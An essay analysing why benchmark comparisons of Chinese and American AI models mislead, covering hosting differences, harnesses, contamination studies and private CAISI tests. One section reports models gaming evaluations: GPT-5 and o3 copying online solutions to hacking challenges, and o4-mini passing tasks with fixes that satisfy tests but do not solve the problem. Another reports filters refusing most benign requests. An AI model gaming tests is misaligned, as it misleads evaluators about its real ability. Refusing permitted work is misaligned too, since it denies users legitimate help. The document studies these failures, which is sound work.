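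Moonshot found similar problems after users complained of odd benchmark scores. It traced many of the cases to wrong temperature or top-p settings, and found widespread differences between its own service and other companies'. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces six checks for hosting companies. One replays a fixed set of tool-calling requests and compares the responses with Moonshot's. Another uses long mathematics answers to reveal memory faults and damage from quantisation that short tests miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

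Moonshot sells access to K2 in competition with the companies it checks, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but testers without that interest have found the same thing. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, and others cut answers off below the length they advertised. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, one host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

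Customers can't easily see the quality of a model's hosting. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 listings for 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. The listings' stated precision ranged from 16 bits down to 4, some listings stated none, and the price of a single model could vary thirtyfold. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model also differed in how much text they accepted and how they handled errors, but it did not measure answer quality.

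American open-weight models have this problem too. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that three diverged noticeably. This could come from heavy quantisation or harmless differences in formatting. But most leading American models are closed, so careless hosting by other companies is more likely to lower Chinese scores than American ones.

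The error is also likely to be largest just after a model's release, when attention is highest and testers want results within a week. Epoch AI found that hosts served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and says that new models often have bugs at first that hosts fix over time.

### Harnesses, budgets and filters

The choice of harness can affect scores as much as the choice of host. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one most testers use.

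Testing models in a common harness is usually good enough for comparing them, while testing the best available product better shows the most a model can do. CAISI mostly used a common harness. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. This affects American models too, so it does not necessarily change the ranking. But it would be misleading to measure the gap by subtracting CAISI's score for a Chinese model from a developer's score for an American one.

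Safety filters are another source of error. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 in two setups. The first was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and a filter that blocks some requests. The second was another company's copy of the weights, with reasoning off and no such filter. K3 refused 70% of harmless requests in the first setup and 4% in the second. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, was 0.94 in the first and 0.508 in the second.

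The audit doesn't show how much of the MASK difference is due to reasoning, because the host, the filter and the reasoning mode all changed together. The cause of the refusals is clearer, since many of the blocked requests came back empty. Empty responses can also distort capability scores. Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93.1% of the benign questions from a biology knowledge test. A tester who counted blanks as wrong would have given K3 at most 7% on those questions, yet the unfiltered copy scored 88.9% on the test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26.4% in the same audit, because a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. Sonnet got 65.1% of the rest right.

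The developer's own service is usually the best reference for how a model should behave, but testers who send it a held-out test may give the questions away. Using another company's service risks bad hosting. Running the weights privately, as CAISI did, avoids both problems but requires a lot of hardware. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes. CAISI ran only a selection of its tests on K3 because of its hosting setup, TechInformed reports, and its overall estimate of the model's cyber capability rests on one benchmark.

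### Models that find the answers

Scores can also be too high because a model finds the answer during the test. In 2025, CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and had people confirm the cases it found. One of the benchmarks in those evaluations was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards, and the models had internet access.

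CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge using an online solution, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, Alibaba's QwQ or the Anthropic models in the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code it was supposed to fix, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. CAISI found neither behaviour in R1-0528.

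This is good evidence that inflated scores are not a specifically Chinese problem, but weaker evidence that Chinese models are less prone to cheating. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and the number of attempts varied between models. Looking up a solution with programming tools also takes skill, and the OpenAI models that managed it were among the most capable in the sample. Every model in CAISI's analysis of guessing on Cybench, including the Chinese ones, tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the challenge, though none succeeded.

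A rerun might not catch any of this. If the second tester also leaves the internet connected, the model can find the same solution again and the scores will agree. Someone has to read what the model did, which is possible for any model whose actions the harness records, whether its weights are open or closed.

### Repeating the training

The most thorough outside examination of a Chinese model's training is probably the peer review of DeepSeek-R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek's existing V3 Base model and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program rewarded the correct ones.

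The training method compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps, the accuracy of the first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek made R1 by adding further stages, including training on examples of readable reasoning.

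The paper gives enough detail for other researchers to try the method, including learning rates, batch sizes and the number of steps. Referees asked for more, and DeepSeek added information about safety and the kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But DeepSeek released only samples of the data. Peer review could test whether the account was clear and plausible, but that doesn't show that someone else could follow it and get R1. Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* describes a critical commentary that objects to the opaque training data and the difficulty of reproducing the work.

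Within days of R1's release in January 2025, engineers at Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* lists the missing pieces as the training pipeline and the synthetic data (training examples written by a model). Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) in early February that the work was "going quite fast". The project's page, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, still describes it as a work in progress.

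Tunstall later refereed the *Nature* paper. He told the journal's news service that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek had not trained R1 on examples from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed the recipe was probably good enough without them. A partial repetition is most useful for showing that the method works for other people, which makes DeepSeek's account more believable but doesn't prove what DeepSeek did.

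DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3 Base, the model it was built on. Anyone who applied the R1 recipe to the published V3 Base would therefore repeat less than 5% of the spending and have to trust DeepSeek's account of the rest. DeepSeek's description of the training data for V3 Base is far too general for anyone to rebuild the model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it used "plain web pages and e-books".

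Nobody appears to have repeated the training of a leading Chinese model from 2026 and published the result. Cost is one obstacle, but undisclosed data would prevent a full repetition even with unlimited money. *Puro-2B* (2026) explains that an outside group would need the exact training text, the order in which it was used and the complete state of the training run, all of which open-weight releases leave out. The paper describes an attempt to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small, older Alibaba model, on consumer graphics cards for less than $5,090. Such a project can show that a laboratory with little money can reach a given level, but not how Alibaba reached it.

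A failed attempt would be just as hard to interpret. If outsiders followed Moonshot's description of K3 and got a weaker model, they might have used worse training text, made a mistake, or lacked examples that Moonshot had obtained from a stronger model. Only the last would count against Moonshot's independence, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without seeing Moonshot's data.

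Some developers release their training data. *Apertus 1.5* comes with its training data and recipes as well as its weights. A comparable release for K3 would help even people who could never afford to repeat the training, because they could search the data for benchmark questions and for text written by American models.

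## Experiments on memorised and newly written test questions

Outsiders can't search the training data of K3 or DeepSeek V4 for benchmark questions, so they look for contamination indirectly. They can check whether a model recognises old test questions, or compare its scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of the same kind. The experiments described here used models from 2025 and earlier, so they are better evidence about how contamination works than about the models now under debate.

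### How much leaked questions can add

Suppose a share c of a benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data. If the model answers a fraction m of the leaked questions correctly, and a fraction p of the ones it has not seen, then:

observed score = c·m + (1 − c)·p

If a model scores 85% on a test where 30% of the questions leaked, and it gets 95% of the leaked questions right, its success rate on the unseen questions is (0.85 − 0.30 × 0.95)/0.70, or about 81%, so the leak added about four points to its score.

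The amount added is c(m − p), so a leak helps a weak model much more than a strong one. With the same leak, a model that could solve 20% of unseen questions would score 42.5%, while a model that could solve 94% would score 94.3%. Two laboratories with equally contaminated data can therefore have scores inflated by very different amounts.

Nobody can work out c, m and p from a score alone. Tests for memorisation help estimate c, and newly written questions help estimate p. Both estimates are rough, partly because the leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

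### Completing half-hidden questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested models' memory of questions. They gave a model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question, then counted how often its continuation matched the rest exactly and how often it went on to reach the right answer.

The experiments mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a collection published in 2021. Given 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

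In one example the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different problem about divisors.

The results for other tests make memorisation hard to doubt. This table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

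| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school contest) | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 could complete the text of many older problems but none of those published after its release. Skill at mathematics would not explain this, since the wording of a 2025 problem is no harder to guess than that of a 2024 one. A model can guess some endings if it sees enough of the question. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which it could not have seen before. The results at 60% and 40% are therefore more convincing.

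The formula gives a rough idea of how much leaked questions could raise a score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on the full MATH-500 questions. If the 54.6% of questions it could complete were the leaked ones, and it solved 90% of them, it solved only about 51% of the rest. If it solved 80% of them, it solved about 63% of the rest. The 90% and 80% rates are guesses, but they show that a leak of this size could plausibly add ten or twenty points to a small model's score.

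The test can also miss contamination. Alibaba built Qwen3-14B by training Qwen3-14B-Base for conversation. The base model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but the finished model completed only 7.4%. The later training probably made the model less likely to continue a question, but probably didn't remove what it had learned from the leaked text. A low completion rate in a finished chat model is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean. Anyone auditing a 2026 model this way would want the base version, which laboratories don't always publish.

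These results are no evidence that Alibaba trained on the tests deliberately. Wu and colleagues point out that web-scale training data includes code repositories where people store benchmark problems next to their solutions, and that removing all such material is very hard. They also found that Qwen2.5 was better than Llama at newly generated arithmetic. Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score was unreliable, but it was still a capable model for its size.

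### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) drew much more attention to Qwen with a stranger experiment in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1, but changed what the program rewarded. In one version, each answer had a 50% chance of being rewarded, regardless of its content. This should have taught the model nothing, yet its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the program rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points.

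The same treatment mostly did not help other model families. Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, a model with published training data, generally showed no improvement or got worse when trained with random and incorrect rewards.

The gains on Qwen also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised many of the older answers, and that almost any training made it better at producing them.

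Researchers tested whether Qwen had improved under random rewards because it was good at mathematics. They used arithmetic problems newly generated by a program, with up to 20 steps each. If the explanation was right, random rewards should have helped here too. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced unstable training with little lasting benefit, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

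This is less decisive than the completion test, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in kind as well as age. They were long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the model got the exact value so rarely that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with school competition problems might not help with these.

#### Habits instead of answers

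Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, based on how Qwen solves problems. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code above 90%. Making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without extra training.

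The model also stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised final answers. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the story around the numbers. It may have learned a method that it applied only to particular kinds of wording, which would make its skill real but narrow. Tests that only change the numbers in old questions could easily miss this weakness.

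Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of a limit in the training method known as clipping. In a typical setting, clipping limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability to within 20% of its old value. The upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out on average, except when a probability has moved past either limit, where it tends to move back toward its old value.

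Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tokens. One that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so both corrections can apply. One that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so only the upward correction remains. Over many rounds, whatever the model was already very likely to write becomes even more likely. This could amplify either a habit, such as writing code, or a memorised answer, so it's unclear from the mechanism alone which produced the gains.

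When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the improvement no longer appeared reliably, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in the February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that the push from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, and report similar gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba family. They argue that the outcome depends on how good the model is to begin with. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards rarely reinforce a mistake and do less damage. Their experiments also relied mainly on MATH-500, so leaked questions could still have helped QwQ. Leakage is a less likely explanation for Llama's gains, given how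 few of the problems Llama 3.1 8B could complete.

#### A starting score that was too low

Part of the improvement may not have been real. *Spurious Rewards* was one of seven papers that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised for understating how good their models were before training. Graphcore Research's summary of the dispute, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the proper starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the final score was 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points over the lower starting score, random rewards added only 6.5 points to what the model could already do under better settings.

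Wu and colleagues found an even larger effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% when they wrapped each question in Alibaba's official chat format, and 72.2% without it. The untrained model without the format therefore did slightly better than the model in *Spurious Rewards* after training on random rewards. Much of that training may have gone toward correcting the model's poor performance with the format. An outsider who tested the model using the chat format would understate its ability by about 20 points.

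#### Newer evidence on both sides

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives the actual text a high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, which showed no signs of memorisation, both measures rose. Yan and colleagues traced the difference to layers 18 to 20 of the network, and could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests by scaling particular units there. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorisation as Qwen2.5-Math.

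This supports the memory explanation, but Yan and colleagues partly assumed that explanation in how they identified leaked questions. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, although a model could also improve by learning the answer format. One of their two main contaminated tests was MinervaMath, and Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the model remembered those answers without remembering the questions, or something other than memory caused some of the gains.

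In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that memorisation does not fully explain the gains from training with random rewards. They tested copies of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training, on newly generated school mathematics problems that could not have leaked. Two copies were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy started at 2.5% and gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs. The later copy, which had also seen a small amount of more focused training data, started at 13.5% and gained 13.7 points.

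Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. An OLMo 2 copy that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. A model can't retrieve the answer to a meaningless question, so the training probably strengthened a general habit, such as working step by step. However, the best runs were exceptional, and average gains in the first experiment were much smaller than the largest ones.

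ICML, one of the field's main conferences, accepted both *Spurious Rewards* and the paper by Yan and colleagues, although they favour different explanations. People at Alibaba have also co-authored papers on both sides, two with Yan and one with Chen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, still treats the question as open and notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

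The completion test is good evidence that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had memorised parts of MATH-500, whatever caused the gains from random rewards, so the dispute over those gains matters less for judging Chinese models than it might seem. The gains alone are poor evidence of contamination, because Mao and colleagues produced them without any leak. None of these experiments included DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they do not show whether other laboratories' data in 2026 had the same faults as Alibaba's in 2024.

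### Writing a second version of an old test

Researchers can measure how much worse a model does on new questions even if they can't tell what it has memorised. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), at the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, which they named GSM1k and kept private.

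The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 problems from the new set in 15 minutes and 4.1 from the old one. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, also did about equally well on both sets.

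The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on them. Yi, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, and Google's Gemma showed the same pattern less consistently. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hardly dropped.

Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that the leading models were good enough not to need the leaked answers than that their data was cleaner. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The mixture formula also predicts only a small drop for strong models, because leaked questions add little to the score once p is close to m.

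GSM1k also showed that contamination and a drop on new questions don't always go together. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8k problems in its training data, yet it did about as well on the new set. Another model, trained with a reward model for mathematics, had one of the largest drops although it gave the text of GSM8k a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have passed on information about the solutions. They add that developers can fit a model to a test by collecting similar problems for training, or by choosing the version that scores best on it.

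These results are for models more than two years old, on a test far too easy for current ones. They are still useful for interpreting a more recent comparison, in which Chinese models did appear to drop further than Western ones.

### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

The AIME, an American school mathematics exam, has 30 new questions every February, so anyone can compare a model's scores on successive years' exams. Nineteen models from 2024 and 2025 have scores on both the 2024 and 2025 exams, based on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's harness. The seven Chinese models lost 21% of their 2024 score on average, and the twelve Western models lost 10.4%. Human contestants did about 4% better in 2025, so that year's exam was probably not harder, at least for people.

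If Chinese and Western models had dropped by the same amount, a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). That is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard. The calculation also treats the models as independent, though many are closely related. The seven Chinese models come from four companies, and three of them are DeepSeek's. Two more, listed as Kimi K2 and Kimi K2-Instruct, are probably the same model tested in two setups. Their 2024 scores are almost identical, at 69.3% and 69.6%, but their 2025 scores are 57.0% and 49.5%. A change of setup can apparently move the result by 7.5 points, which is close to the difference between the two groups.

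Individual models also have a large influence on the group averages. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2.4%, less than most of the Western models, even though the completion test had found memorised AIME 2024 questions in smaller Qwen3 models. GPT-4o lost 60%, the most of any model, but its score fell from 15% to 6%, a difference of fewer than three questions. Without GPT-4o, the average Western loss falls from 10.4% to 5.9%, and the gap between the groups grows.

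Measuring in percentage points avoids exaggerating drops from a low starting score. The Chinese models lost 13.7 points on average and the Western ones 4.5, which makes the difference look more reliable. But points can understate drops from a low starting score, since a model that starts at 15% can't lose more than 15 points.

The mix of models may matter more than either choice. Nine of the twelve Western models reason at length before answering, but only three of the seven Chinese ones do. Reasoning models tend to lose less on the new exam, so the Western group had an advantage unrelated to nationality. Separating the two kinds changes the comparison, as this table of average losses shows. The table also includes data from GAIR, a research laboratory in Shanghai, and Vals, an American testing company, which both tested different sets of models.

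| Models compared | Chinese models' loss | Western models' loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 21.0% | 10.4% |
| Reasoning models only (3 Chinese, 9 Western) | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Other models (4 Chinese, 3 Western) | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| GAIR's data | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vals's data | 11.2% | 10.8% |

If the Western group had contained the two kinds of model in the same proportions as the Chinese group, its average loss would have been about 17%, leaving a gap of less than four points. But this calculation depends heavily on GPT-4o. A more reliable comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's V3 0324, which don't use long reasoning and started with fairly similar scores. GPT-4.1 lost 20.6%, and V3 0324 lost 21.2%.

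The reasoning models provide the best evidence of a real difference between Chinese and Western models. MiniMax-M1 lost 28% and DeepSeek's R1-0528 lost 14.9%, while the nine Western reasoning models lost between 1.1% and 11.8%. But this group includes only three Chinese models, and one of them, Qwen3, did as well as the American leaders, so it would be wrong to generalise to Chinese models as a whole.

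The other two datasets weaken the case further. The gap is about four percentage points in GAIR's data and almost zero in Vals's, although excluding Meta's models raises the latter to about two points. Both datasets include many weaker models, which adds noise and makes the results less relevant to the frontier. Even so, a large and general difference between Chinese and Western models should have shown up more clearly.

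#### What the 2025 exam could measure

Only three of the 19 models, DeepSeek's original V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, came out before the 2025 exam took place, so the others could have had its questions in their training data. A model that had seen both exams might do equally well on them and appear to generalise perfectly, so a small drop does not rule out contamination. The scores of the three older models fell by 33.7%, 60% and 3.9%, but three models are far too few to compare countries.

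People also found that close variants of several 2025 questions were online before the exam. These would have helped every model that had seen them, including the three older ones, and made the drops smaller than on entirely new questions. It isn't clear whether they helped one group more than the other.

Thirty questions is also a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 80%, the difference between its scores on two such exams has a standard error of up to about 10 points, and averaging repeated runs removes only part of that error. Some of the remaining error cancels out when all the models take the same exams, but an exam with slightly more geometry or combinatorics could still favour models that are stronger in those topics.

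I read these results as weak to moderate evidence that several Chinese models from mid-2025 generalised less well to new competition mathematics problems than the leading American models did.

These results don't show that anyone trained on the 2024 exam, let alone deliberately. A model's score could drop by the same amount if its developer trained it on too many problems that resemble old exams, chose between versions by their AIME scores, or taught it a narrow set of skills from another company's model. A drop in competition mathematics also doesn't imply an equal drop in programming or office work.

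### Tests that keep changing

Test questions can end up in training data once they are published, so some benchmarks replace theirs regularly. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, LiveBench updates its questions over time, and SWE-rebench keeps collecting recent programming tasks from public code repositories. Other testers keep their questions private, which protects a test for longer but makes it harder for others to check.

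A renewed benchmark only helps if its questions are newer than the model. AIME 2025 was a fair test for memorisation in Qwen2.5, but it was more than a year old when DeepSeek released V4. AIME 2026 also predates V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so a high score from any of them doesn't rule out contamination. A leaderboard that combines old and new questions, or lists models without their release dates, can hide this problem.

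Open-weight models have an advantage here over closed ones, because a downloaded copy doesn't change after its release. Anyone who downloaded K3 in the summer of 2026 can test it on questions written that autumn and be sure the questions were not in its training data, as long as the model has no internet access during the test. A closed model may have changed since its release, so testers can't be sure of this. For this one purpose, Chinese releases are better evidence than most of the American models they compete with.

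A fair comparison between countries would match Chinese and American models by approximate release date, type and score on the old questions. Every model would then take the same new test in the same harness, with enough questions to detect a difference of a few points. Testers would also need to check that the new questions were as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues did this using people and models whose training data was older than both sets.

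The AIME is no longer hard enough to detect contamination by comparing scores on old and new exams. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both solved nearly every question when CAISI gave them OTIS-AIME 2025, a practice version of the exam. Leaked answers can add only a point or two to scores that high, so a new exam of the same difficulty will show almost no drop whether or not the old one leaked. Contamination could still matter a great deal on harder tests, where models can solve fewer questions unaided and memorised answers can raise the score much more.

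## Outside tests on benchmarks the developers did not choose

Newly written questions protect a test against contamination only until someone publishes them, so outside testers can extend that protection by keeping some questions secret. They can also guard against benchmark selection by choosing their tests before they see a model's results, so that they can't quietly drop a test with an inconvenient result.

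Neither protection is complete. A developer that knows roughly what a secret test contains can train its model on similar tasks, and a tester that chooses subjects in advance can still choose ones in which it expects one side to do badly. CAISI gave cybersecurity a fifth of the weight in its overall estimate for DeepSeek V4, after finding the year before that DeepSeek's models were especially weak at it. A government has good reasons to care about cybersecurity, but a test of school mathematics alone would have shown almost no gap.

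Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. The model receives a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. In May 2026 CAISI promised an in-depth description, but its July report still gave only a short one. V4's score has a standard error of 5.4 points, which suggests that PortBench has fewer than 100 tasks. Auditors have found major faults in about a quarter of the tasks in other benchmarks, and outsiders can't look for similar faults here. CAISI could reduce the problem by publishing the tasks once it retires the test.

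A held-out test may also be more exposed to one country's developers than to the other's. CAISI's other private test of V4 used puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning problems from the ARC Prize Foundation. These puzzles are "semi-private", meaning a few outside organisations may have seen them. CAISI reaches American models through cloud services and runs Chinese weights on its own servers, so any questions that leak during testing are more likely to reach American companies. There is no evidence that anyone has trained on them.

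### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

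CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and found that its standing depended heavily on the subject. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, half a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on SMT 2025, which uses problems from a Stanford mathematics contest. But it solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

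Compared with Anthropic's Opus 4, K2 Thinking scored 5 to 18 points higher on a science test and two mathematics tests, but 7 to 16 points lower on two hacking tests and the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Which model looks more capable therefore depends on which of these tests are used.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the pattern most clearly because it includes private tests. GPT-5.5 was then OpenAI's best model, and GPT-5.4 mini was a smaller, cheaper one.

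| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
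| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |

V4 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on all five mathematics and science tests, but trailed by 33 to 39 points on the last three rows. For one of these, CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the rest statistically. For another, ARC-AGI-2, it averaged the puzzle scores differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, so the scores in the table don't match the foundation's official ones.

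Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond, by 91.4% to 90.9%, and on two of the three mathematics tests. On PortBench it scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding when using a similar number of tokens. On PortBench, however, it scored well below Opus 4.6, which was older than both, and no better than V4.

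GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than its programming results suggest. It scored 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, nine percentage points behind Opus 4.8. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months before.

### Why some gaps are wide and others narrow

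The V4 table roughly fits the pattern contamination would produce, except that the widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. If DeepSeek's training data contained the public questions, V4 would look level with the best American models on public tests and fall behind on private ones. K2 Thinking also trailed GPT-5 by 33 points on Cybench, even though that test is public and its solutions are online.

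These two exceptions don't rule out contamination. Leaked text may raise scores on exams much more than on hacking tests, because a model can simply repeat a memorized exam answer but still has to carry out the steps of a memorized hacking solution.

CAISI ran the two programming tests in the same harness, and V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. This looks like better evidence for contamination, but GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6, another American model, also grew, from 2 points to 18. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, because rewriting a whole program is a bigger job than fixing one fault in it.

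Comparing V4 with GPT-5.4 mini is a more direct check. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for a cost comparison after excluding American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. If contamination had greatly inflated V4's public scores, an American model with similar public scores should have beaten it on the private test. Instead, V4 beat GPT-5.4 mini by three points on PortBench, about the same as its average lead on the seven public tests. This is only one comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini may have seen public questions too, but it suggests that V4's uneven results are typical of models at its level, wherever they come from.

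The gap on public tests is narrow partly because of saturation, which occurs when models score too highly for a test to separate them. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 failed 10% of the questions and GPT-5.5 failed 4%, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio was almost the same on PortBench, where V4 failed 56% and GPT-5.5 failed 22%. A six-point gap near the top of the scale can therefore hide a large difference in reliability. However, the GPQA-Diamond ratio is very uncertain because the gap is only about twice its standard error, and some failures may be due to faulty questions.

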